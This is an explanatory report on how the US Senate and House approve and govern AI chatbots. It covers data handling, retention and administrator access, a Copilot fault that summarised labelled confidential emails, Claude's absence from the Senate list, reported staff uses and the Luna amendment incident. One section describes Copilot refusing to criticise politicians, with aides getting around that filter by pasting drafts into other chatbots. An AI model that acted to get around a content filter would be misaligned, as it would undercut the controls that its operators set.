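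The CIO also wrote that the controls protecting other Senate data also protect Copilot Chat data. This fits Microsoft's promise to encrypt customers' data, keep each customer's data separate, and apply the same contract terms to prompts as to emails and files.

#### What Copilot Chat can see

The CIO told staff that Copilot Chat has no access to Senate data unless they share it in a prompt, and that it does not search internal drives, shared folders, email or Teams chats on its own. This is the main difference from Microsoft 365 Copilot, a fuller product that can draw on a user's files, emails and chats. If the aide asked what the office had told the hospital chain last year, Microsoft 365 Copilot could look for the old emails, but with Copilot Chat the aide would have to paste them in.

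Microsoft lists some exceptions. In its Edge browser, if a certain setting is on, Copilot Chat can use whatever page the aide has open, including one on an internal network. An organisation can also connect Copilot Chat to agents that draw on shared files. The CIO's description is accurate for an ordinary chat, but whether it holds more broadly depends partly on how the Senate has configured the product.

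If the aide uploads the draft questions to Copilot Chat instead of pasting them, Microsoft puts the file in the aide's OneDrive. Copilot Chat stops using the file when the chat ends, but the copy in OneDrive presumably remains until someone deletes it.

#### The confidential email fault

Organisations can label an email as confidential and set a rule that stops Copilot from processing it. In early 2026 a coding error let Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such rules, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in its advisory of 3 February.

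Microsoft deployed a fix that month and kept monitoring the problem, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. CPO Magazine reported that confidential emails from before 20 February may have been affected and that Microsoft called the error a "non-issue". That is too dismissive, because the software failed to follow a rule that customers had set. However, the fault seems to have involved users' own mail folders, which is much less serious than showing the emails to strangers.

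The CIO sent the memo less than three weeks after 20 February. The CIO described the Senate's version of Copilot Chat as unable to read email. If so, the fault should not have affected it. But Microsoft uses the name "Copilot Chat" for features with different levels of access, so an aide who had read about the fault could reasonably have wondered which ones the Senate had. There is no public evidence on whether the fault affected Senate accounts.

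### ChatGPT Enterprise

With ChatGPT Enterprise, the hospital questions go to a service that OpenAI runs itself. OpenAI has also offered ChatGPT Gov, which a customer installs in its own space on Microsoft's cloud, but the CIO did not name that product in the memo.

OpenAI encrypts the text on its way to the company and in storage. This protects it from someone who taps the connection or steals a disk, but OpenAI's systems still have to decrypt it so that the model can work on it. Customers can also control their own encryption keys, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, but it is not public whether the Senate does.

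OpenAI does not train its models on Enterprise chats by default. An administrator can choose to share the organisation's data to improve the models, according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, but nothing suggests that the Senate has done so.

A more likely problem is that the aide uses the wrong account. ChatGPT lets people stay signed in to a work account and a personal account and switch between them. The two stay separate, so if the aide pastes the hospital questions into the personal account, OpenAI's consumer terms apply and the Senate's administrators cannot manage the chat. The owner of an organisation's workspace can block switching.

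How ChatGPT handles an aide's request for news depends on which version of ChatGPT Enterprise the Senate bought. OpenAI runs a separate version for customers that need a federal security authorisation. It has fewer features, and its web search uses pages that OpenAI has already stored, so the results may be out of date, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. A customer cannot convert an ordinary workspace into this version, but OpenAI can do a one-time transfer of the workspace's users and their chats. The product name in the March memo could refer to either version.

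### Gemini

Google handles the hospital questions under its contract for Workspace, its package of email, documents and storage. It promises that, without permission, no person will review the text and no generative AI model outside the customer's organisation will be trained on it. To find recent news, Gemini searches Google's own web index. Google encrypts the query and removes it from its search logs. The Workspace contract covers these searches too, which on paper is simpler than Microsoft's separate terms for Bing.

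Gemini can also draw on an aide's Gmail, Drive, calendar and Google chats if the administrator allows it. This may matter little at first, because Senate offices keep so much of their work in Microsoft 365 that an aide's Google account could be almost empty when the licence arrives. The account would fill up as the aide used it.

An aide can also share text with Google by accident when giving feedback. In Gemini's side panel in programs like Google Docs, a user who rates an answer can tick a box to send Google the prompt and the answer. An aide who reports a bad summary this way might send the senator's draft too. Google may keep feedback for up to 18 months, but does not train the Workspace models on it.

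Google does not run a separate cloud for government. In *Gemini in Workspace apps and the Gemini app are first to achieve FedRAMP High authorization*, Google managers Rison and Hin (2025) presented this as an advantage because public bodies get new features as soon as companies do. But it also means that the CIO's assurance about Copilot Chat's government environment doesn't apply to Gemini.

### How long the companies keep chats

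The published terms give customers a good deal of control over storage:

| | Copilot Chat | Gemini app | ChatGPT Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual storage period | Depends on the customer's policy | 18 months | Until the user deletes the chat |
| What the customer can choose | Its own retention policy | 3, 18 or 36 months, or no saved history | Any period of at least 90 days |

Even with saved history switched off, Google keeps a new Gemini chat for up to 72 hours. OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025) gives a minimum retention period of 90 days for ChatGPT Enterprise. The Senate has not published the retention periods it chose.

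When an aide deletes a ChatGPT chat, OpenAI schedules it for removal from its systems within 30 days, but can keep it longer for legal or security reasons, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A file that the aide saved separately stays even after the aide deletes the chat that used it. If the hospital questions were in an uploaded document, the aide might have to delete both the chat and the document.

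Organisations can use OpenAI's compliance logs to audit their staff's activity, but OpenAI keeps the logs for only 30 days. Customers that want a longer record have to keep downloading them, which could be a problem for the Senate if it wants a permanent one.

### Who can read the chats

An organisation's administrators can see much of what its staff type. Microsoft tells Copilot Chat users that their IT administrators can view their prompts, the answers and any Bing searches. Google gives administrators logs of how staff use Gemini. OpenAI tells people with work accounts that an administrator may be able to read, export and delete their chats and files, but only the workspace's owner can set up the most sensitive kind of access.

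Until late May 2026, OpenAI said in its published privacy terms that only users could view their conversations within an organisation. On 28 May it changed the wording to make clear that administrators could view them too, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI also expanded its right to keep deleted chats where this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. The CIO had approved ChatGPT Enterprise eleven weeks earlier, so staff who read OpenAI's privacy page in March may have wrongly believed that administrators could not see their chats.

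Administrators' access to chats is more sensitive in the Senate than in a company because senators compete with each other, and an aide's chats might contain a negotiating position or an attack on a rival's bill. If the Sergeant at Arms' staff administer the accounts, they could in principle read chats from both parties' offices. This risk may not be new, since the same office already runs the Senate's computers. It is not public who holds the administrator's powers for each product, or whether they need a senator's permission to use them.

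### Federal security authorisations

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services, which run on a supplier's computers and reach users over the internet. A federal agency can reuse the evidence from that review instead of starting from scratch. The level of the review depends on how much harm a breach could do. "Moderate" is for information whose exposure could cause serious harm, and "High" is for information whose exposure could cause severe or catastrophic harm, such as some health and emergency service records.

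The Gemini app, and Gemini inside programs like Gmail and Docs, have had High authorisation since March 2025. That authorisation does not cover Gemini in Chrome, which can read the web page a user has open, or Gemini Notebook (formerly NotebookLM), which answers questions about uploaded documents. An aide could move from the Gemini app to either one without noticing any change in security. The CIO approved "Google Workspace with Gemini Chat", and it isn't clear whether that includes either product.

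ChatGPT Enterprise has a FedRAMP Moderate authorisation, but sources differ on its date. FedRAMP's official listing gives 9 January 2026, two months before the memo, while OpenAI (2026) announced it only on 27 April, seven weeks after. OpenAI used FedRAMP 20x, a faster route that relies more on automated checks, and FedRAMP had put ChatGPT Enterprise on a priority list. If the January date is right, the CIO could have relied on the authorisation. Otherwise the CIO must have relied on other evidence, which would have been allowed because FedRAMP serves executive agencies and the Senate makes its own decisions.

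The CIO wrote that Copilot Chat meets "federal and Senate cybersecurity requirements" but did not name them. The CIO approved Gemini and ChatGPT for the same Senate data even though their federal authorisation levels differ, so the Senate apparently did not require the High level. A FedRAMP review covers how well a company protects the text it receives, and it can't stop an aide from sending something that should have stayed in the office.

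### What staff should keep out

The Senate AI Policy advises staff to keep personally identifiable information and physical security information out of AI tools, according to POPVOX Foundation's account in The Spokesman-Review. That seems less strict than the House guidance, which, according to the Washington Post investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer, puts constituent information off limits.

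Federal agencies generally use "personally identifiable information" to mean any information that can identify someone, alone or combined with other details. A Social Security number qualifies, but so can a job title together with the name of a small town. The Senate's definition is not public. If it is similar, a document will often still contain personally identifiable information after the name is removed.

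"Physical security information" also has no public definition. The term would plausibly cover alarm codes, the floor plan of a senator's home-state office, and the times when guards change shifts. It could also cover a senator's travel plans. An aide who asks Gemini to tidy up the schedule for a week of town halls might be telling it where the senator will be and when.

The policy may set these limits because it covers AI tools in general, including those cleared only for non-sensitive material as well as the products that the CIO cleared for official data. The limits also make sense for the approved products, because they store chats that administrators can read, and the Copilot fault showed that a company's controls can fail. An office can set stricter rules. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, does not let her staff upload anything that contains personal information about constituents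 or about her.

### Classified material

Classified information is material that the government has formally decided would harm national security if it got out. People with the right clearance may handle it only on systems and in rooms that the government has approved for it. FedRAMP authorisation, even at the High level, covers only unclassified information. An aide who pasted a classified report into ChatGPT would therefore break rules separate from the Senate AI Policy.

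Neither party's side of the Intelligence Committee told the Times how it handles chatbots. Questions that contain no classified text are probably the harder cases, because of the risk the CIO raised in 2023 that individually harmless prompts can together reveal sensitive information. After a closed briefing on a foreign port, an aide might ask Gemini for public information about that port, then about a type of submarine, then about the country's shipyards, and so reveal the briefing's subject.

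### A constituent's letter about a late benefit

Senators' offices receive many letters asking for help with a federal agency, and a chatbot can draft a decent reply to most of them. Such a letter might come from a widow who drove the school bus for 31 years in a town of 900 people. Her husband died on 4 March. She applied for a Social Security survivor's benefit, has heard nothing for four months, and has stopped buying her heart medicine. She includes her address, telephone number, Social Security number and claim number.

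If the aide follows the Senate's advice, the letter has to change a good deal before any of it goes into a chatbot:

| In the letter | What the aide could enter |
|---|---|
| Her name, address and telephone number | A blank to fill in later |
| Her Social Security and claim numbers | Nothing |
| Her husband's name and the date he died | "Her late husband" |
| Her job and her town | Nothing |
| Her heart medicine | "The delay is causing hardship" |
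| Four months without an answer | The same |

The aide can ask for a short, sympathetic reply telling a constituent whose survivor's benefit is four months late that the office will contact the Social Security Administration. Leaving out details that identify the constituent makes very little difference, because a first reply hardly needs them. The Post described the equivalent House rule in much the same way, saying that staff may use a chatbot to help answer a constituent but must not reveal who the constituent is.

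The details in the later rows of the table could still identify the person, though many people would stop after removing the obvious identifiers in the first two. A town of 900 is unlikely to have two retired bus drivers whose husbands died on 4 March, and someone could find the name in an obituary in minutes. With web search on, the town's name might also end up in a query to Bing.

Uploading a scan of the letter would undo this work, because the scan contains every detail and its file name may include the widow's surname. The aide should also write the prompt from scratch or paste in a cleaned copy, instead of asking Copilot for help while the original is open. Microsoft notes that a user can prompt Copilot inside Word with a relevant document open, and here that document would be the widow's letter.

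When the draft comes back, the aide adds her name and checks the facts. *AI Tools for Casework*, a guide for congressional staff, warns that chatbots can give false information that sounds very convincing. Here, the draft might promise a payment date that Social Security hasn't set. An office that wants a standard procedure can adapt the *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template for congressional offices that includes a section on prohibited uses. The template recommends checking the Sergeant at Arms' latest guidance first.

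Even a careful aide cannot make the letter fully anonymous within the Senate. The chat is stored under the aide's account with a date and time, and the office's files show whose letter the aide was answering then. Anyone who could see both records could match the chat to the letter's writer.

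## Why may House staff use Claude when Senate staff may not?

Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI and Google. The House's administrators have cleared it for official work, but the Senate's have not, and the Senate has not publicly explained why. A House aide who received the widow's letter could ask Claude to draft a reply, with a manager's approval, while a Senate aide could not use Claude for the letter.

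The chambers can differ because each has its own computer systems and its own office to approve software. Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation told AEI in June 2026 that this confuses staff, who may meet aides from other offices for coffee and find that they don't have the same tools. The rules differ too, as far as outsiders can tell from accounts of unpublished policies:

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
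| Chatbots | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Data | Nothing sensitive, such as constituents' information | Senate data, with advice to leave out personal and physical security information |
| Talking points | With a manager's approval | An example of routine work for Copilot Chat |
| Letters to constituents | With a manager's approval | No public rule |
| Banned uses | Deepfakes, personnel decisions, finalising legislation | No public list |
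| Review of new tools | Chief Administrative Officer, who sends recommendations to a committee of members | Sergeant at Arms, with an AI Governance Board |

The House offers more products but seems to limit their use more tightly. Talking points are the clearest example. The Senate's CIO suggested using Copilot Chat for them, while a House aide has to ask a manager before using AI that way. Some senators may well require their own staff to ask first too.

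### The House AI policy

The House's AI policy, House Information Technology Policy 8 (HITPOL 8), took effect on 28 August 2024, according to ExecutiveGov. The Chief Administrative Officer (CAO), whose office runs the House's computers, announced it to the House in September. According to progress reports by the Committee on House Administration, which began with *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023) and ran until December 2024, the committee requested the policy from the CAO in August 2023. The reports also show that the CAO shared a draft in March 2024 and submitted a formal version in late June.

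In May and June 2024 the CAO also discussed the draft with Senate officials. They therefore knew something about the House's approach more than a year before the Senate created its own framework, though there is no public evidence of how much the Senate borrowed from it.

The policy follows five principles, or "guardrails", which the committee drew up after a private meeting with House officials and outside experts in March 2024:

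- People make the final decisions, especially those with significant effects.
- Offices have clear policies on privacy, security and ethics, and keep an accurate list of the AI they use.
- Someone tests each tool before staff rely on it, and keeps checking it afterwards.
- Offices are open about how they use AI, and consider disclosing when it has helped to draft legislation.
- Members and staff receive training in what the tools can and cannot do.

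The committee disclosed that it had itself used an AI tool partway through drafting these principles, to help make the text clear and short.

The guardrails are too general to settle which uses are allowed. According to POPVOX Foundation's account of the policy in The Spokesman-Review, House staff may generally use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information and no major decision. An aide could use it to summarize a published report on rural hospitals without asking anyone. A manager has to approve more sophisticated uses, such as drafting a letter to a constituent or talking points for the member, probably because the member signs the letter, speaks from the talking points and has to answer for any mistake in them.

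According to the Washington Post investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the House forbids staff from using AI to make deepfakes, make personnel decisions or finalise legislation, and from entering sensitive material. For example, a chief of staff may not let Gemini choose between two job applicants. An aide may ask Claude to help write a bill, but a person has to settle the final text.

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, recording or video of a real person. The committee described this ban more narrowly than the newspapers did, as covering deepfake images made and used without the owner's permission. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a Virginia Democrat whose illness had affected her speech, announced that she was using an AI model of her earlier voice. A ban on all synthetic likenesses, even those made with consent, might have stopped her from speaking that way on the House floor.

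#### How the House reviews a tool

House staff can propose a new use of AI by filling in a form. The CAO's office carries out a cybersecurity review, and senior staff then discuss the request in the AI Center of Excellence, a coordinating group drawn from existing teams. The office sends a recommendation to the Committee on House Administration. Elected members therefore have a role in the House's process, which may not be true in the Senate.

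The committee wrote that HITPOL 8 had created a framework for judging requests by risk, and that the House could approve some quickly, such as those for AI in technology for people with disabilities. Eight days after the Senate memo, Wilson (2026) gave a House appropriations subcommittee a less flattering account in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*. She wrote that every technology submission went through the same assessment whatever its risk, that reviews of more than a year were not uncommon, and that some submissions never got a formal reply.

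Both accounts could be accurate if the House sorts uses of AI by risk but puts every product through the same cybersecurity review. Wilson has an interest in faster reviews, since her foundation wants Congress to adopt AI more quickly and she was asking for $500,000 to speed them up. She also knows the process well as a former deputy staff director of the committee that oversees it.

Contract terms can also differ between the chambers. Government Executive (2024) reported a House official's testimony that the House approved ChatGPT Plus in 2023 only after securing changes to its terms and conditions. Nothing suggests that the Senate automatically got the same changes, so the chambers may have approved even the same product under different terms.

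### How the House first barred Copilot and then bought it

In March 2024 the CAO told offices that it would remove the commercial version of Microsoft Copilot from House Windows devices. Catherine Szpindor, then the CAO, wrote that her cybersecurity office saw a threat of "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services", according to GZERO Media's *Congress keeps it old school*. The decision did not rule out every Microsoft chatbot, and Microsoft was already working on a version for government. House offices could also keep using ChatGPT Plus.

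The Senate's 2023 notice had let staff try Bing AI Chat, the forerunner of Copilot, with non-sensitive data. Within a few months, the two chambers had reached nearly opposite decisions about closely related products from the same company. This difference can be explained without a political quarrel with Microsoft.

The CAO's office kept testing, and by the autumn of 2024 it was trying out Office 365 Copilot, which works inside programs like Word. The House bought its 6,000 Copilot licences the following summer. According to the Post, officials thought the product suited a chamber that already ran on Microsoft software and was a more secure way to keep congressional work inside one system. The licences were for one year, according to POPVOX.

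In theory, an office needs its own AI policy before it can get Copilot. Microsoft's training began in February 2026, a month after offices could first sign up.

The Post did not explain why about half of the licences were still idle in August. Some offices may not have written a policy, some aides may not have had time for the training, and others may have preferred another chatbot. POPVOX found that House offices spent about $112,400 on OpenAI's products and $13,400 on Anthropic's between January 2025 and March 2026. From January to March 2026, as Copilot became available, identifiable spending on AI tools was three and a half times what it had been a year earlier. Offices evidently kept paying for other tools even though the House had bought Copilot centrally.

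### Copilot's refusal of political requests

Copilot refuses to criticise parties, politicians or political groups, a limit that matters more in Congress than in most workplaces. A House staffer shared one such reply with the Post: "I can't create content that criticizes or condemns political parties, politicians, or political groups." The reply gave tweets attacking Democrats or Republicans as examples.

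Ethics rules bar election campaigning in congressional offices, but official work there still includes criticism. A press aide may have to explain why the member opposes the president's budget or respond to a statement from the other party's leaders. The filter probably affects members of the minority party more often, because they spend more of their time objecting to what the majority does.

Aides can't easily predict what the filter will block. It might let Copilot list a bill's costs but block a statement that the sponsor has ignored them. An aide could ask Copilot for only the facts and write the criticism by hand, which would also leave the political judgement to a person.

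One good argument for the filter is that taxpayers fund the licences, and many would object if the House's official software produced attacks on the party they support. Microsoft also sells to offices of both parties and has little to gain from drafting insults for either. But if Copilot refuses, a House aide can paste the draft into ChatGPT or Claude. The text then leaves the single system that House officials wanted staff to use, which may undermine one of the reasons for buying Copilot.

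The Post described the filter only in the House's Copilot. Senate staff have Copilot Chat, a more limited product, and the CIO did not mention political requests in the March memo. If Copilot Chat has the same filter, and Gemini and ChatGPT refuse fewer political requests, Senate aides would have a practical reason to accept the offer of a licence for one of them.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

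The March memo came out during a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. By 11 March the administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which can keep its technology out of federal systems, and Anthropic had sued, RedState reported. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according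 to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

WDBO mentioned the dispute and Claude's absence from the memo in the same sentence. RedState ended its article by noting that Claude's maker was the only one of the companies suing the federal government, though it acknowledged that the CIO had not referred to the lawsuit or the designation. Neither outlet reported any evidence that the dispute had influenced the CIO.

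#### The case for a connection

The Sergeant at Arms is responsible for the Senate's security, and the government had just called Anthropic a security risk. The Sergeant at Arms could easily have decided to wait for the courts to rule, even without instruction from a senator.

The dispute could also have made Claude harder for the Senate to buy, even if the administration's action did not bind the Senate. If that action kept Anthropic off the General Services Administration's price list, the Senate would have had to arrange its own purchase. There is no public evidence that this happened.

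#### The case against

Claude was missing from the Senate's list long before the dispute. The March 2026 memo lists the same three companies as the CIO's 2023 notice, so their products had a head start over Anthropic's. Claude's omission from the memo therefore looks like a continuation of the old list.

The political explanation also does not easily explain why the House kept Claude. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026, and both faced the same dispute. Yet Wilson listed Claude among the House's approved tools in June, and the Post did so in August. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, told the Post that one of her aides preferred Claude and that she would not fault him for it. If pressure from the administration had been strong enough to keep Claude out of the Senate, one might expect some sign of it in the House.

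Comparing the House with the Senate is useful but imperfect, because dropping a tool that staff already use is harder than declining to add one. The House may have approved Claude before the dispute and then seen no reason to reopen the question, but the date of approval is unclear. RedState attributed the permission to guidance from 2024, while the New York Times dated only the general AI policy and did not say when Claude joined the list.

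Funding may also explain part of the difference. House offices have been paying for Claude from their own budgets, so the House could approve it without buying any licences. The Senate pays for its licences centrally, so adding Claude on the same terms would have meant negotiating another contract, and the Sergeant at Arms may have thought two products were enough to begin with.

#### Separate review queues

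An ordinary review backlog could also have caused the difference between the chambers. Hemingway did not name the 40 or more tools her office had under review in April 2026, so the public does not know whether Claude was one of them.

She also did not say how long a review takes. Wilson complained that House reviews took more than a year, and the Senate may be faster. But if the Senate takes about as long, a product that entered its queue when the framework began in October 2025 could still be waiting a year later. Nine months without an approval would then be normal, whatever Senate officials thought of Anthropic.

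The backlog and the older list seem enough to explain the March omission without the dispute. The dispute may have mattered more later, because once the appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's designation, a cautious official had a better reason to give Claude the lowest priority. The Senate's review records could settle much of this. The political explanation would be much stronger if the CIO's staff were close to approving Claude in February and stopped in March, but hard to sustain if no one had asked for a review by March.

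### Whether the Senate has approved Claude since

As far as public reports show, the Senate had not approved Claude by early December 2026. Wilson told AEI on 5 June that Claude was still not approved there, and the Post's August investigation listed it as available only in the House. *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026) reported that, as of 23 September, the three products from the March memo were still the only AI chat tools that Senate staff could use for official work. Chen also mentioned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but any company's agent would face a separate obstacle in the Senate.

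No other company's chatbot is known to have joined the Senate's list either. The makers of the other tools under review seem to have waited as long as Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the Senate singled Anthropic out.

The Senate is unlikely to have approved Claude without the public hearing about it, because the March memo reached the Times within a day and reporters have been watching for Claude in particular. But neither chamber publishes a list of its tools, as Wilson told FedScoop in March, so the Senate may have cleared minor tools for non-sensitive data only without public notice, since these would attract much less attention.

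## What do congressional aides use chatbots for, and how reliable are the results?

Congressional aides mostly use chatbots to summarise long documents, look things up and write first drafts. Several say this saves them hours a week. The tools still produce made-up information, and how often depends heavily on the model and the task. Most detailed accounts come from the House, and there is very little public evidence of what Senate aides have done with official data since March.

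### Reported uses

The fullest account is the Washington Post investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer, for which reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers. In April 2026 the news site NOTUS asked senators about their own use of AI for its article *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*. Quartz (2026), the Washington Examiner and AEI add examples from offices and trainers.

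| Task | Who described or did it | Chamber | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising agency reports of 40 to 50 pages | A committee aide | Senate | Washington Examiner |
| Making a poster for a hearing | Ted Cruz's staff | Senate | Washington Examiner |
| Analysing nonprofits' requests for funding | Senator Brian Schatz | Senate | NOTUS |
| Finding energy data during a hearing | Senator Angus King | Senate | NOTUS |
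| Listing a city's reporters and TV stations | Sydney Broome, a press secretary | House | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Writing briefing memos from a database of bills | Julie Fedorchak's office | House | Quartz |
| Translating federal guidance for constituents | District offices | House | AEI |
| Suggesting hearing witnesses and questions | A subcommittee | Not stated | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
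| Writing amendments to spending bills | A Republican aide | Not stated | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

A Senate committee aide spoke to the Washington Examiner in April 2025, when Senate staff could use chatbots only with non-sensitive data. The aide used ChatGPT to summarize reports from bodies like the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone companies, and to turn raw data into tables, but never gave it anything sensitive. "If something jumps out, I go to the full report," the aide said. That is sensible, but it only works if the summary includes the important points. If ChatGPT leaves out a new fee, for example, the summary won't prompt the aide to check the full report.

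Most of the other Senate examples involve senators rather than aides. More than a dozen Democratic senators told NOTUS that they were experimenting with chatbots, most commonly Claude, which the CIO has not approved for Senate data. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, uses Claude as a thesaurus. King, a Maine independent, consulted it on his phone while questioning the energy secretary about cancelled wind and solar projects. He was asking about energy capacity, which is public information, so this doesn't show that he gave Claude official material.

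Suggesting witnesses may be the most consequential use in the table, because the few people a committee invites to a hearing shape what senators or representatives hear about a subject. A chatbot will probably favour experts who appear often in its training text, which would help people who are already prominent. Staff can correct for this if they treat the chatbot's list as a starting point. The aide who described this use to the Post said the subcommittee also used AI to help generate the questions. The Post did not report whether any of the suggested witnesses testified.

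Aides disagree most about using chatbots to write in the lawmaker's name. Broome, who works for Cleo Fields, a Louisiana Democrat, asks Claude to find a reporter's email address but writes the email herself. One Democratic staffer told the Post that his office was feeding a tool his boss's past statements so it could imitate the boss's voice. Staff for Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat in the House, built a bot from everything he has published and use it to keep track of his positions, but he told NOTUS that he does not use it to write his speeches.

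Aubrey Wilson, a trainer at the POPVOX Foundation, told AEI that one of the most common early requests was for bill names that make a good acronym. Her favourite use is asking a chatbot to explain a complicated policy in words a constituent would understand. She also sees many offices translating information about federal services. An aide who uses a chatbot to translate disaster loan guidance into Vietnamese may not be able to read the result, so the office would need a Vietnamese speaker to catch errors such as a wrong deadline.

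### Time savings

Broome estimated that AI saves her three or four hours a week. That would be 8 to 10 percent of a 40-hour week, a useful but modest saving. Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, said her office's ChatGPT database was "saving dozens and dozens of hours every week of staff time", Quartz reported. That total is for the whole office. If she meant 48 hours, and the office employs the 18 permanent staff that House rules allow, the saving is less than three hours per person.

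These are users' own impressions. Nobody quoted in the reports seems to have timed the same job with and without a chatbot, or subtracted the time spent on checking. The Senate committee aide made the most specific comparison, saying that ChatGPT reformats data in 30 seconds instead of 15 minutes. That is plausible for a mechanical task whose result is easy to inspect, but it is weak evidence of time saved on a briefing memo, where checking the facts may take longer than typing the memo.

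Chatbots also add to aides' work. Marci Harris, head of POPVOX Foundation, said in the Quartz article that staff were already overwhelmed and that AI was making this worse, because lobbyists and constituents now use it to send longer and more detailed material. Reading that material could take up all the time an aide saves on drafting, even if that were three hours.

No public survey of congressional staff appears to show how many aides use these tools. Agility PR Solutions' *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026) found that 96 percent of Washington "policy insiders" use AI daily, but they are a different group from congressional aides. Wilson, by contrast, told AEI that many of the staffers she trains have never logged on to ChatGPT or written a prompt. Her trainees may use AI less than most aides do, since offices that ask for training may need it more.

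CNBC found that 44 Democratic and 27 Republican House members' offices, about one in six, bought ChatGPT in the year to 31 March 2026, according to Quartz. The count leaves out free accounts and Copilot, so the share of offices using chatbots is higher. POPVOX's *Expenditure trend scan* shows the House spending more on Otter.ai, a transcription service, than on Claude, which suggests that transcribing meetings is a common use, though it gets less attention than speechwriting.

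### The Luna amendment

On 24 June 2026, a summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill on the House Rules Committee's website included the time 11:25 AM, some question marks and the words "Claude responded:" partway through. Anna Paulina Luna, the Florida Republican with an aide who prefers Claude, had proposed the amendment. A Washington Post reporter shared a screenshot, which spread quickly, according to The Advocate (2026).

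The text after those words was an ordinary description of the amendment, which would make the defence secretary designate military activities at the southwest border as a "named operation", as quoted in The Verge's *Congresswoman denies staff used AI to write defense funding amendment*. The text before them included the meaningless phrase "increasing example specific factors". A staffer had apparently copied part of the conversation along with Claude's answer. The New Republic's *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill* reported that the office's description has since changed.

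Luna's explanation changed too. She first posted that her staff had "used AI to correct a draft text and didn't edit", and that most staff use it. According to Engadget's *C'mon, you don't need an AI to check your spelling*, those posts disappeared, and she then wrote that staff had used AI only to check the summary's spelling and grammar. Soon afterwards she called the text an "AI summary of the bill that's also used for spellcheck". Her posts leave it unclear whether Claude wrote the summary or only corrected its spelling.

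The incident shows that someone in Luna's office put a chatbot's output into the public record without reading it properly, and that nobody caught the mistake before publication. *Incident 1641* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records that Luna confirmed using Claude for the summary but not for the amendment itself, so the incident doesn't show that Claude wrote the amendment. Nor does it show that Claude got a fact wrong, since the visible mistake was a person's copying error. It also happened in the House, with a product that the Senate has not approved.

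Luna went further, writing that "NO Legislation is ever drafted with AI" because the House's legislative lawyers write all bill text and are not allowed to use AI, according to The Advocate. Her claim is harder to accept because a Republican aide told the Post that he uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. Both could be partly right if he sends Copilot's drafts to the lawyers and they rewrite them, but the lawyers would still be starting from text written with AI.

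One embarrassing summary among hundreds of amendments doesn't show how often aides use chatbots this way. A more careful aide would have deleted the two telltale words, and no one outside the office would have known.

### How much of Congress's text is AI-written

In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Nicholas Decker tried to measure this with Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. He ran it on the whole Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings, and the full text of every bill from the two Congresses that began in January 2023 and January 2025.

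Pangram classed 25 percent of the documents submitted to the Congressional Record over the latest three months of data as AI-generated. About 3 percent of floor speeches were largely AI-written, compared with 26 percent of "extensions of remarks", which members add to the Record without reading aloud, often to congratulate a retiring fire chief or a winning school team. The apparent share for speeches nearly doubled when those written with some AI help were included.

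The 25 percent figure therefore mainly reflects ceremonial writing, and doesn't show that a chatbot writes a quarter of what lawmakers say in debate. Decker also found much higher use in the House than in the Senate. This is partly because House members submit more extensions of remarks, but a gap remained after he accounted for that and for House members being younger.

The reliability of these numbers depends on how often Pangram produces false positives, which are human-written texts that it labels as AI. Decker described the program as exceptionally accurate and said its makers stress that it has no false positives, though a reader commented that there could hardly be none. If Pangram wrongly flagged one in every hundred human-written texts, about a third of the floor speeches it flagged would be mistakes, but only about one in 35 of the flagged extensions of remarks. The high figure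 for ceremonial text is therefore fairly reliable, unless Pangram wrongly flags tributes more often because people also write those to a formula.

The sample's earliest documents date from just after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it includes nothing from before chatbots were widely available. A simple check would be to run Pangram on the Congressional Record for 2019, which would show how often it flags text as AI-generated when people almost certainly wrote it.

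Decker also asked whether AI had changed what Congress does. He used Claude to score the ideology of each text and found that AI-written text was more socially progressive within both parties, by about 30 percent of the gap between the parties. He thinks this reflects the chatbots' writing style and the kinds of text people choose to write with AI. The effect was smaller in bills and seemed to come from resolutions rather than substantive legislation. He found no increase in the number of bills members produced once he accounted for how productive they already were.

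He originally reported that staffers keep their AI habits when they change offices. He withdrew the claim after finding an error in how he had accounted for the general rise in AI use, and now says there is no evidence for it. The post's introduction still contains the claim, so anyone citing it could miss the correction.

A commenter from POPVOX Foundation praised the work but raised three objections. The chambers have approved different tools, which could explain some of the variation in use. The House's Copilot sometimes blocks political text, which could affect which documents show signs of AI. And the number of bills is a poor measure of productivity, since AI might improve oversight, casework or the quality of bills without increasing their number.

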